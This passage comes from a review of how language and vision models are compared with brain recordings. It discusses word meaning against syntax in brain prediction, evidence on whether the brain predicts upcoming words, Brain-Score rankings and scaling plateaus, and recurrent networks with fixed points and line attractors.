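A model could predict the brain's response to a story quite well from the words alone, ignoring their order, because a passage about dogs uses different words from one about aeroplanes. However, sentences with the same words can describe different events, as in "The dog chased the postman" and "The postman chased the dog". A high prediction score therefore does not show that a model and a brain represent sentence structure in the same way.

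In 2024, Carina Kauf and others used fMRI responses in the language network to study what makes models similar to the brain. They found that the meanings of words contribute most to this similarity, according to both Nakagi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. The title of Kauf's paper states that syntactic structure is not the main contributor.

Comparisons between words with and without context also suggest that individual words account for much of the predictive accuracy. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, word features alone reached a correlation of about 0.05 in the left superior temporal gyrus, and context added about 0.01. Yang and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with FastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers. FastText scored at least as well as BERT in all three languages, although GloVe, a similar model, had done poorly in Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison.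 Yang and colleagues used a story with simple grammar and gave BERT little context, so their study may have understated what context can add.

Because fastText and BERT also differ in their training and size, a fairer test compares BERT's last layer with its own input layer, which has no information about context. In English, the last layer explained variance that the input layer did not in 46 of the 416 regions, and the reverse was true in no region. Context therefore improves the predictions in some regions, but Yang and colleagues did not find the improvement concentrated in the areas usually associated with context.

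Nakagi and colleagues approached the question by removing information from the models. They used a method that changes a layer's activations as little as possible while making a chosen feature impossible to read out with a weighted sum. The table shows how much this lowered the average score across the cortex for layer 13 of a Japanese version of Llama 3.1:

| Information removed | Drop while speaking | Drop while listening |
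|---|---|---|
| Length of the utterance | 8% | 8% |
| Words used | 42% | 34% |
| Parts of speech | 29% | 30% |
| Purpose of the utterance, such as a question | 26% | 31% |

Removing the words used had the largest effect in both cases. But the percentages overlap, because a feature that identifies the word "dog" also identifies it as a noun. The features also ranged in size from 6 to 1,000 columns, and erasing a larger one can remove more of the representation, whatever its content. When Nakagi and colleagues removed the features one after another to reduce the overlap, word information made the largest separate contribution in the angular gyrus, a parietal area, in all seven participants. In primary auditory cortex during listening, utterance length contributed most in five of the seven. A text model can thus predict activity in an area that processes sound partly because the model's activations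 reflect how much speech occurs in each second.

There is also evidence that grammatical structure plays a part. Nakagi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Oota, Gupta and Toneva in which syntactic features contributed strongly. In Guo and colleagues' data, models trained mainly on English became less accurate as grammatical distance from English increased. This decline was 2.3 times as steep in the inferior frontal gyrus, which is associated with syntax, as in a posterior temporal area associated with word meaning. Each slope is based on only three languages, and the researchers note that differences in signal quality could produce the same pattern.

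These tests do not isolate who did what to whom. The two sentences about the dog and the postman contain the same words with the same parts of speech, so removing either kind of information does not test whether the model represents the two events differently, or whether the brain's response depends on that difference.

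## Does the brain predict the next word?

Language models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to be better at predicting brain activity. Some researchers have concluded that the brain predicts words too. This conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The brain anticipates upcoming words, meaning that it represents something about a word before the word arrives.
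- Its expectations are graded, like a language model's probabilities.
- Next-word prediction is the reason that language models' activity resembles the brain's.

Even if the brain anticipates words all the time, the models could match it for some other reason. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* describes how the idea of anticipation went from highly controversial to widely accepted, although the study itself found a limit to it.

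### Responses to unexpected words

The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 1/4 and "postman" 1/64 after "The dog chased the". The surprisal of "cat" is then 2 bits and that of "postman" is 6 bits, a difference of 4 bits for a probability gap of about 1/4. Raising the probability of "cat" by 1/4, to 1/2, would lower its surprisal by only 1 bit. Surprisal therefore mostly separates unlikely words from very unlikely ones.

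People read words with high surprisal more slowly, according to *What's Surprising About Surprisal*. In *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022) tested whether brain responses also vary with surprisal. They used EEG recordings of 19 people who listened to an hour of an audiobook, and MEG recordings of three people who each listened for nine hours. They used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each word.

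Heilbron and colleagues compared three statistical models of the recordings. The baseline included the sound of the speech, the frequency of each word and how hard it was to fit the word's meaning into the context, but nothing about prediction. The second model assumed that people guess a word only when the context strongly suggests one, and that each guess is either right or wrong. Under this model, the average response should grow in proportion to a word's improbability. The third model used the surprisal of every word.

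The surprisal model best predicted recordings left out of the fitting, both across the EEG group (p = 0.005 against the guessing model) and in each MEG participant. The effect also occurred outside highly predictable contexts and for function words such as "the". It peaked 400 milliseconds after a word began, like the N400, an EEG response to unexpected words. Heilbron and colleagues also calculated how unexpected each word's part of speech, meaning and speech sounds were. Each of these measures explained some brain activity that the others did not, in partly different areas, although the result for speech sounds was only marginal in one of the three MEG participants.

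These results are good evidence that the brain is sensitive to graded probabilities. They are less direct evidence of anticipation, because the response comes after the word has begun, and an improbable word may simply be harder to combine with what came before. Heilbron and colleagues controlled for one measure of this difficulty, but no single measure is likely to capture all of it. In *Lexical Frequency and Sentence Context Influence the Brain’s Response to Single Words*, surprisal also predicted MEG responses to words in scrambled sentences, where the next word is much harder to predict. These studies also don't explain why language models match the brain, since Heilbron and colleagues used GPT-2 only to measure how expected each word was.

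### Activity before a word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs that listeners predict each word before they hear it. They first asked 50 people to read the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each word from the ten before it. The guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. People can evidently make predictions much like GPT-2's when asked, but this does not show that they do so while simply listening.

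Nine patients with ECoG electrodes then listened to the podcast without being asked to predict words. Goldstein and colleagues fitted encoding models at many moments before and after each word began. They first used GloVe's features, which ignore context, because GPT-2's activations also contain information about earlier words. On average across 160 electrodes, a word's features predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, which is called *pre-onset encoding*. Activity before a word was also higher when GPT-2's predictions of the next word were more confident.

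Correlations between neighbouring words could produce pre-onset encoding even if the listener predicted nothing, so it is less direct evidence of anticipation than it seems. In a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so an encoding model can use the features of "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which occurs before "Holmes" begins.

Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out. They gave each word a list of random numbers, so that related words no longer had similar features, and removed repeated word pairs. Pre-onset encoding remained, as it did when they used GloVe and removed the information shared with the previous word.

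#### The same signs in systems that cannot predict

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these precautions were enough. They first found pre-onset encoding in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. During parts of the period before a word, the encoding was 17%, 25% and 46% stronger in the three people if GPT-2 XL had predicted the word correctly. Researchers had treated both the early encoding and its increase for predictable words as signs that the brain predicts.

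Schönmann and colleagues then replaced the brain recordings with two things that cannot predict upcoming words. One was the GloVe features of the word being spoken at each moment. The other was the sound of the speech, described by its strength in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. In both cases, the features of a word predicted what came before it, and did so better for predictable words.

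Neither of the usual corrections eliminated pre-onset encoding in the sound recordings. One removes repeated word pairs, and the other removes everything in a word's features that a linear model can predict from the previous word. The corrected features still identify the word, so the regression can relearn which sounds usually precede it. The corrections also failed on the podcast from the 2022 study.

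Schönmann and colleagues also analysed MEG recordings of 27 people who had listened to computer-generated speech. They found pre-onset encoding, but it was not reliably stronger for predictable words in either the brain recordings or the sound. The brain results therefore matched the sound in both data sets, as expected if the stimulus produces the effect. However, each person in the second data set had heard less than a tenth as many words as each person in the first, so the recordings may have contained too little data to detect a difference.

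This is a strong objection to using pre-onset encoding as evidence of prediction, but not to the idea that the brain predicts words. Schönmann and colleagues accept that language processing involves prediction, citing the many studies of responses to unexpected words. They suggest counting pre-onset encoding in the brain as possible evidence of prediction only if its score is higher than the score for the stimulus itself. Their MEG scores were not higher, but they note that scores from ECoG, which is less noisy, might be.

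#### Wrong guesses and early representations

One result from 2022 is harder to explain by correlations with the next word. Goldstein and colleagues found that when GPT-2's most likely word was wrong, brain activity before word onset matched the word GPT-2 had predicted, and activity after onset matched the word people actually heard. The brain seemed to represent the predicted word even though it was never spoken. They obtained similar results with the guesses of human readers.

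But GPT-2's guess is based on the preceding words, so it is likely to be closely related to them, perhaps more closely than a surprising word is. An encoding model could then use the features of the wrong guess to predict responses to those earlier words. Repeating the comparison with speech sounds instead of brain recordings would help distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) analysed the podcast ECoG recordings and the ten-hour MEG recordings. When they removed the influence of the previous eight words from each word's features, pre-onset encoding hardly changed. They then tested whether the activity before a word resembled the brain's response to hearing it. If the brain activates a word's representation early, an encoding model fitted to activity after the word begins should also predict activity before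 it.

Most of the encoding before a word's onset is not an early version of the brain's response to that word. A model fitted to activity about 300 milliseconds after onset, when the response was strongest, predicted activity during at most the last 400 milliseconds or so before onset. When Azizpour and colleagues removed from the earlier activity everything it shared with the later activity, this overlap disappeared, but most of the pre-onset encoding remained.

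The test could still miss a prediction that the brain represents in a different form. Even after the word's onset, the relation between word features and brain activity kept changing, so a model fitted at one moment often failed at another. Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge that the word had no stable representation for a prediction to match. Their result is stronger evidence against early activation of a word's usual representation than against anticipation in general.

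Controlled experiments provide some evidence of anticipation without relying on models fitted to continuous stories. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* describes an EEG experiment by Wang and others, in which sentences led people to expect either an animate or an inanimate word. Before the expected word appeared, patterns of brain activity were more similar between two sentences that led people to expect an animate word than between two that led them to expect an inanimate one. However, Azizpour and colleagues point out that the one-second gap before the word may have encouraged people to guess in a way they would not in ordinary listening.

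### Looking several words ahead

The brain might also anticipate the general meaning of the next few seconds rather than a particular word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested this with fMRI recordings of 304 people, who listened to short stories for an average of 26 minutes each. They predicted the recordings from GPT-2's activations for the current word, then added its activations for a group of seven later words. The *forecast score* is the resulting improvement:

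F(d) = R(current word and later words) − R(current word)

Here R is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and d is the distance from the current word to the last word in the group. The score peaked at a distance of eight words, or 3.15 seconds of speech, where adding the later words improved predictions by 23%. Scores tended to peak at longer distances in frontal areas than in temporal areas. When Caucheteux and colleagues separated grammatical structure from meaning, the score peaked at five words for structure and eight for meaning.

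The later words could have improved the predictions because they are related to words people had already heard. Caucheteux and colleagues found a similar but smaller improvement when they replaced the real later words with words generated by GPT-2. This fits the idea that the brain forecasts likely continuations, but GPT-2 generates its words from the earlier text, so they may also just describe that text better.

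Azizpour and colleagues did not find the same effect in ECoG or MEG. Adding the next word's features did not improve predictions of brain activity until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, by which time the next word had usually begun. The previous word's features still helped after the current word had begun. In these recordings, the brain's response to a word evidently continued after the word ended, but there was no sign that it started before the word did.

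Because fMRI is slow, Caucheteux and colleagues combined the features of all the words within each 1.5-second image. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the fMRI result may therefore reflect anticipation of a broader context rather than of particular words. Another fMRI study, *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, found that inferior parietal areas respond to surprisal calculated over longer time scales. These areas are therefore sensitive to a longer stretch of earlier speech, but the finding doesn't show that they represent words several seconds in advance.

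### Why language models match the brain

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predict the next word more accurately tend to have higher brain scores. This is the main argument that next-word prediction explains the match between models and brains. But a model has to represent a lot about language to predict words well, and those representations could help predict brain activity whether or not the brain has the same objective.

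Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models predict brain responses well because they capture a wide variety of linguistic features. They found that the ability to predict future words was neither the only nor the best explanation of why some representations match the brain better than others. Within a single language model, the representations best at predicting future words were worse models of the brain than some others.

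Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, developed the argument by comparing layers. They tested six language models on the podcast ECoG recordings and on fMRI recordings of three people who each heard about 20 hours of stories. For each layer, they measured how well its activations predicted the next word, using the average surprisal of the correct word. They also measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, as Nakagi and colleagues did in their dialogue study.

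Surprisal fell from layer to layer and was always lowest in the last one. But the layer that best predicted the brain was 40–70% of the way through the model, near the peak in intrinsic dimension. If next-word prediction explained the differences between layers, the correlation between surprisal and brain prediction should be close to −1. Across all the layers of the six models, the rank correlations with brain prediction were:

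| Recordings | Surprisal | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | −0.63 | 0.88 |
| ECoG | −0.31 | 0.83 |

Once Cheng and colleagues had accounted for intrinsic dimension, surprisal explained nothing further in the fMRI data. Meaning and grammar were also easiest to extract from layers near the peak in intrinsic dimension, while superficial properties of the text were not. Cheng and colleagues therefore attribute the match with the brain to *abstraction*, the construction of features that are not apparent from the surface of the text. The model's last layers then use these features to predict the next word.

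High intrinsic dimension alone is not enough to predict brain responses well. Cheng and colleagues built sets of random features with increasing intrinsic dimension, but their correlation with fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 despite having a lower dimension. The relation between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction was also weaker in three speech models, with rank correlations of 0.40 for fMRI and 0.29 for ECoG. Intrinsic dimension does not identify a layer's features, so this account leaves open which of them matter for predicting the brain.

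The comparison of layers shows that a layer can resemble the brain without being good at predicting the next word. It is weaker evidence about the training objective, because training on next-word prediction shaped the middle layers too, and their features eventually contribute to the model's prediction. As one model trained, its intrinsic dimension and its ability to predict brain activity rose together, but language models also get better at predicting words as they train, so this does not favour either explanation.

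Caucheteux and colleagues tested the objective more directly by changing it. They trained GPT-2 further to predict both the next word and the original model's representation of the word eight places ahead. Compared with further training on the next word alone, this improved predictions of activity in frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2%, but not in auditory areas. The objective therefore has some effect, although the new one may have helped by producing more abstract features, as Cheng and colleagues' account would suggest.

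Models trained on other objectives, such as multilingual BERT and Whisper, also predict brain responses to language, so next-word prediction is evidently not the only way to learn features that match the brain.

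## What makes one model score higher than another

A model's training objective, size, architecture and training data may all affect how well it predicts the brain. To separate these influences, researchers have to run many models through the same tests. In vision, some of the largest comparisons use a platform called Brain-Score.

### Brain-Score

Martin Schrimpf started Brain-Score as a doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT Quest now develops it with the Swiss university EPFL and describes it as an open-source platform where researchers upload models and see how closely they match brain activity and human behaviour across dozens of data sets. Höfling and colleagues note that it originally dealt with the ventral stream and still images. Version 2.0 also covers language, and other laboratories can add data sets and tests as plug-ins.

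Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used five of the vision tests:

| Test | What the model has to match | Images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 102 neurons | 315 textures |
| V2 | 103 neurons | the same 315 textures |
| V4 | 88 electrodes | 2,560 images |
| IT | 168 electrodes | the same 2,560 images |
| Behaviour | which objects primates confuse with which | 240 images |

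For each brain area, they measured linear predictivity from one layer of the model, fitting on 90% of the images and testing on the other 10%. They repeated this ten times and scored the predictions by correlation. For the behavioural test, they trained a simple classifier on the model's responses to 2,160 labelled images and correlated its confusions on the test images with those of primates. Finally, they divided every score by its noise ceiling and averaged the five results.

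The platform also gives separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, as well as neural, behavioural and overall averages. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) used all of these scores to compare 12 networks.

#### What one average hides

An older version of the ranking shows how much the overall average depends on the choice of tests. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) compared 25 models, including CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections. The average then covered V4, IT, behaviour and "object solution times", a comparison of how long the model and IT need to identify the object in each image. Five of the 25 models scored as follows:

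| Model | Rank | Average | V4 | IT | Solution times | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S | 1 | 0.471 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.382 |
| DenseNet-169 | 2 | 0.412 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-152 v2 | 6 | 0.406 | 0.658 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.377 |
| VGG-19 | 17 | 0.394 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0 | 0.338 |
| AlexNet | 23 | 0.366 | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.245 |

CORnet-S ranked first because of its score on solution times. The other models were all feedforward and had no time course to compare, so they scored zero on this test. Without it, DenseNet-169 would have come first with an average of 0.549, just ahead of CORnet-S with 0.544. VGG-19 had the best V4 score of all 25 models but came 17th overall.

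AlexNet came 23rd because of its low behavioural score, even though it predicted IT exactly as well as ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Across the 25 models, IT scores ranged only from 0.542 to 0.606, while behavioural scores ranged from 0.180 to 0.389. In a plain average, the tests on which models differ most have the most influence on the ranking, so a model can rank much higher than another without predicting brain activity any better.

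The average also doesn't reflect conditions that the data sets leave out. Fide and colleagues point out that Brain-Score and similar benchmarks rely on passive viewing. In their recordings, networks predicted IT less well while the monkeys performed a task.

### More computing power

Models that researchers download usually differ in several ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision models themselves. They used convolutional networks, vision transformers and the recurrent CORnet-S. They built one small network, ResNet18, in 22 widths, from a sixteenth of the original to four times the original. They also varied the number of training images, from one per category to the full ImageNet and EcoSet collections, each with more than a million labelled photographs.

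They then fitted curves relating a model's score S to C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³:

Behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Brain recordings: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

For three amounts of training, these curves give:

| Operations in training | Behaviour | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

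The score for brain recordings levels off at 0.48. Each tenfold increase in computing power closes about 31% of the remaining gap to that limit, so most of the improvement comes early. The behavioural score has no limit below 1, but each tenfold increase closes only about 13% of the remaining gap to 1. On this curve, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take roughly 10³² operations, about ten trillion times as many as in the middle row. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range of models they trained.

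Behavioural scores rose with the models' accuracy at recognising objects, which is not very surprising, since the behavioural test is itself an object-recognition task. Among the brain areas, IT gained most from extra computing power and V1 least. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same plateau when they trained networks by contrastive learning, so the plateau doesn't come from the use of labels.

They also separated the effect of larger models from that of more training images. With all the available images, they estimate that enlarging the models would raise the score to at most 0.44. Adding images would raise it to 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet. The difference is small, but adding images also used computing power more efficiently. With ten times the computing power, it would be best to use about five times as many images and only double the size of the model.

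### Architecture, images and objective

The kind of training image matters as well as the number. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, models trained on images of places scored lower than the curve for general photographs would predict, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved scores.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, reached a similar conclusion with 224 models. They picked out groups of models that differed mainly in one property and compared how well each group predicted human visual cortex. Convolutional networks did about as well as transformers, and models trained on images alone did about as well as models trained on images with captions. The set of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Many models with clearly different representations got similarly high scores, so Conwell and colleagues suspected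 that the usual fitting methods are too flexible. Another possible reason is that the models share the features that match the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions of a network that best match the brain are those that very different networks also learn.

Architecture affects scores when training data are scarce. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, ordinary convolutional networks matched the brain recordings fairly well even before training, and CORnet-S did well after training on few images. Vision transformers started lower and needed many more images to catch up, but with enough training all the architectures reached similar scores. Convolutional networks have some knowledge of images built in, such as that an edge can occur anywhere, which transformers have to learn. Most of the models that Conwell and colleagues compared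 had probably already learned it.

Their finding that the choice of objective matters little also seems to hold only among objectives that already produce good features for recognising objects. Zhuang and colleagues' earlier macaque experiments included weaker objectives, such as restoring colours or estimating depth, and networks trained on these predicted IT poorly.

The training objective may matter more for moving scenes. Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, used families of networks to predict hours of human brain and behavioural recordings. They found that two abilities, recognising objects and recognising motion regardless of what is moving, account for the organisation of visual areas. Both abilities emerged in networks trained only to model how the world changes over time. They suggest that the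 visual pathways for objects and for action could likewise have developed from one goal.

Other results are less favourable to this idea. Höfling and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which video models best predicted early visual areas, but training on the meaning of scenes mattered more for the ventral and dorsal streams. In the 2021 macaque study, networks trained to predict the next frame of a video did worse than contrastive networks. Predicting change may help only if the network predicts something more abstract than pixels.

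### Do better recognisers still make better brain models?

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT better. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and others reported in 2023 that this relation had reversed, with the most accurate networks becoming worse at predicting IT. Gokce and Schrimpf regard their results as consistent with this work, but they found only a plateau, not a decline.

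Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025), in *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)*, tested whether newer networks had improved at matching brain responses to inanimate objects. Ten people had viewed 72 such objects in an fMRI scanner. The distinction between animate and inanimate things accounts for more of the variation in ventral stream responses than any other, so a model can get a fairly good score on a mixed set of pictures by capturing that distinction alone. To score well on inanimate objects only, it has to capture finer differences.

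Torres Diaz and Alvarez chose the five models with the best overall neural scores on Brain-Score in April 2025 and the five best for each of V1, V4 and IT. They added DINOv2, a large self-supervised vision model. None of these models matched the brain better than AlexNet did in any of three regions, from early visual cortex to the front of the ventral stream, and most did significantly worse than AlexNet. In the region at the front, every model scored well below the noise ceiling.

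Torres Diaz and Alvarez used RSA without reweighting any features, whereas many Brain-Score tests use regression. If a newer network contains the right distinctions but gives them less prominence, regression would find them but RSA would not. Torres Diaz and Alvarez acknowledge this, and also note that AlexNet had no such advantage over newer networks when Conwell and colleagues tested it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which includes animals and people. Still, AlexNet's IT score in the 2019 ranking came from regression, and it was as good as the scores of much deeper networks. RSA and regression scores have each shown little or no improvement on some data, despite a decade or so of progress in computer vision.

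### The plateau in other recordings

The five Brain-Score tests use a small number of electrodes in macaques, so the plateau could be specific to those data. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) repeated the analysis on eight data sets covering macaque electrodes and human fMRI, EEG and MEG. Scores levelled off in all eight. Models from outside the paper's own collection followed the same curves. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar levels despite large differences in size and training data.

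More accurate models still had higher average scores, although the gains became small among the most accurate. This does not support a general decline in scores as accuracy rises. But the average covers all the brain areas and data sets, so scores could still decline in inferior temporal cortex (IT) alone.

The plateau's height varied greatly between sets of recordings. When Gokce and colleagues compared ways of fitting models to the brain, ordinary linear regression gave noise-corrected correlations of 0.80 for one set of macaque recordings, 0.69 for the Natural Scenes Dataset and 0.25 for one of the EEG sets. The limit of 0.48 in the earlier study therefore can't be a general measure of how similar current networks are to visual cortex.

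The plateau may not be a limit of the networks. Gokce and colleagues also varied the number of brain responses used to fit the regression, and scores rose steadily as they added more. For four of the six data sets in this analysis, the fitted curves reached 1 when extended beyond the data. For the macaque recordings and the Natural Scenes Dataset, which had the highest scores, the curves levelled off at around 0.9 and 0.8. Taken literally, the curves that reach 1 would mean that the networks already contain everything needed to predict those responses, and that researchers lack only enough data to find the right weights. This is weak evidence, because the curves extend so far beyond the data, but it is a reason not to treat every plateau as a failure of the models.

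Training the networks further on brain recordings also raised their scores slightly. One vision transformer's score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

### Size and training in language models

The first studies of scale in language models found no plateau in prediction accuracy. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth reported in 2023 that each doubling of a model's size raised the accuracy of fMRI predictions by about the same amount.

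Later work has made size look less important. Hosseini and others found in 2024 that a language model can predict brain responses well after training on about as much language as a child encounters, far less than large commercial models receive. In 2025, AlKhamissi and others argued that the match improves mainly while a model is learning the rules of language, and that the world knowledge and reasoning it acquires later are less closely related to activity in the brain's language network.

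Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, looked for the smallest model that predicts brain activity as well as a large one. They used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories, and models from three families, ranging from about 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In all three families, models with 3 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. In the Qwen family, the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters differed by 0.000 on average, and both beat the 1.5-billion model by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling. The 7-billion model did slightly worse than either, so scores did not rise steadily with size before leveling off.

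However, Oota and colleagues gave the models at most 20 words of preceding text. Larger models may be better at using a long context, and this limit would hide that advantage. In Nakagi and colleagues' study of dialogue, scores increased as the models received more of the preceding conversation.

Oota and colleagues also compressed the models. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits. Two of the three methods they tried left the brain scores almost unchanged, but the third, GPTQ, consistently lowered them. *Pruning* sets the smallest weights to zero. The scores held up when 10–25% of the weights were pruned but dropped sharply beyond that, especially in the smaller models.

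Oota and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and found that compression damaged the representations of grammar, word forms and the links between sentences, but brain scores mostly stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the match depends on knowledge of linguistic rules, unless fMRI scores are too coarse to show the damage. They may well be, since the meanings of individual words account for so much of these scores.

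### A dispute over Gestalt tests

People see separate elements as a whole when, for example, the elements lie close together or along a smooth line. Psychologists call this *Gestalt* grouping. Behavioural tests of grouping usefully complement tests of object recognition, because a network could classify objects correctly without organising the image as a person does.

Some evidence suggests that networks learn to group parts of an image as they are trained on more images. Lonnqvist (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision*, tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on contour integration, which means joining separate fragments into an outline. People integrate some arrangements of fragments more easily than others, and models with the same bias recognised the fragmented objects better. The bias was stronger in models trained on more images. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026),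 in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, report that transformers trained without labels group parts of a scene into objects much as people do.

In an August 2026 conference paper, Marin Dujmović and others challenged the use of such tests. They concluded that networks that perform well on one of Brain-Score's Gestalt benchmarks "do not support human-like Gestalt processing". A network may score well on a fixed set of images by relying on some other regularity in them. Bowers (2022) had argued more broadly that researchers should judge models of vision by how well they explain the results of experiments designed to test hypotheses, rather than by which model makes the best predictions.

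Networks may group elements as people do in some tasks and not in others, so the two positive studies don't settle the question. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with published human data on four grouping tasks, including recognising silhouettes and finding the odd one out among coloured marks. Several proprietary models agreed with people much less than their accuracy on standard benchmarks would suggest.

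## Brain-like activity in networks trained only on a task

Some studies train a network only to do something an animal can do, such as choosing between two targets or keeping track of its own position, and use brain recordings only for comparison. This largely avoids a problem with regression, which can make a network look similar to a brain by choosing the right weights for its features. After training, researchers look for patterns in the network's activity that neuroscientists have also found in the animal's brain. If such a pattern appears, the demands of the task may be the reason the brain has it.

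This argument can fail if other networks do the task equally well without the pattern, or if the researchers built the pattern in through their choice of outputs and constraints.

### Recurrent networks and fixed points

Many of these tasks unfold over time and require memory, so the networks are usually recurrent, like some of the models of late responses in IT. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, describe theirs by two equations:

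τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b_in + ξ)

z = W_out h + b_out

Here h is the list of all the units' activations, which together are the network's *state*. The state changes in response to the inputs u, the units' effects on each other (W_rec h), constant biases b_in and random noise ξ. The function σ keeps activations positive, the term −h makes activity fade unless something sustains it, and τ sets how fast the state changes. The output z is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

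A *fixed point* is a state that the network stays in as long as its inputs do not change. After a small push away from it, the deviation in certain directions is multiplied at every time step by roughly the same number, called an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, only an eighth of the deviation is left after three steps, so the network returns to the fixed point. If it is 1.5, the deviation more than triples in three steps and the network moves away. If it is 1, the deviation stays and in effect stores a memory of the push. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which make the state rotate around the fixed point.

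*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Its networks were trained to keep reporting the last signal from each of three inputs, which occasionally sent +1 or −1. The three remembered signals have eight possible combinations, and a typical trained network had a stable fixed point for each, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the network's state to the correct corner when a new signal arrived.

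Researchers can calculate a network's fixed points because they know all its weights, but they have to infer a brain's dynamics from recorded activity. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) provides simulated recordings for testing models meant to do this.

### Choosing which evidence to use

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed two macaques moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the dots' main direction or main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

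The recordings did not fit well with the common hypothesis that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex. In one monkey, strong, irrelevant motion affected motion-related activity more than moderate, relevant motion did. Yet the strong, irrelevant motion hardly affected the monkey's choices.

To find out how a circuit could receive evidence and still ignore it, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial. Its weights started random, and the researchers did not use the recordings in training.

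The trained network's activity resembled the monkeys' in several ways. As evidence accumulated, the state moved gradually along one direction, which was nearly the same in both contexts. Motion and colour also each pushed the state in its own direction, whether or not they were relevant.

The researchers then worked out how the network ignored the irrelevant signal. In each context, the network's fixed points lay approximately along a line, called a *line attractor*, with one of the two choices at each end. The position of the network's state along this line stored the evidence accumulated so far.

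A two-dimensional example shows how the network selected the right evidence. Suppose the line is the horizontal axis and the state starts at (0, 0). A pulse of motion takes it to (1, 1) and a pulse of colour takes it to (1, −1), so both initially move it one unit along the line. When the pulse ends, the state returns to the line, moving perpendicular to what Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*. Suppose this vector is (1, 1) in the motion context. The state then moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0) after a motion pulse, but from (1, −1) back to (0, 0) after a colour pulse, so only the motion pulse has a lasting effect. In the colour context, the selection vector is (1, −1) and the results are reversed.

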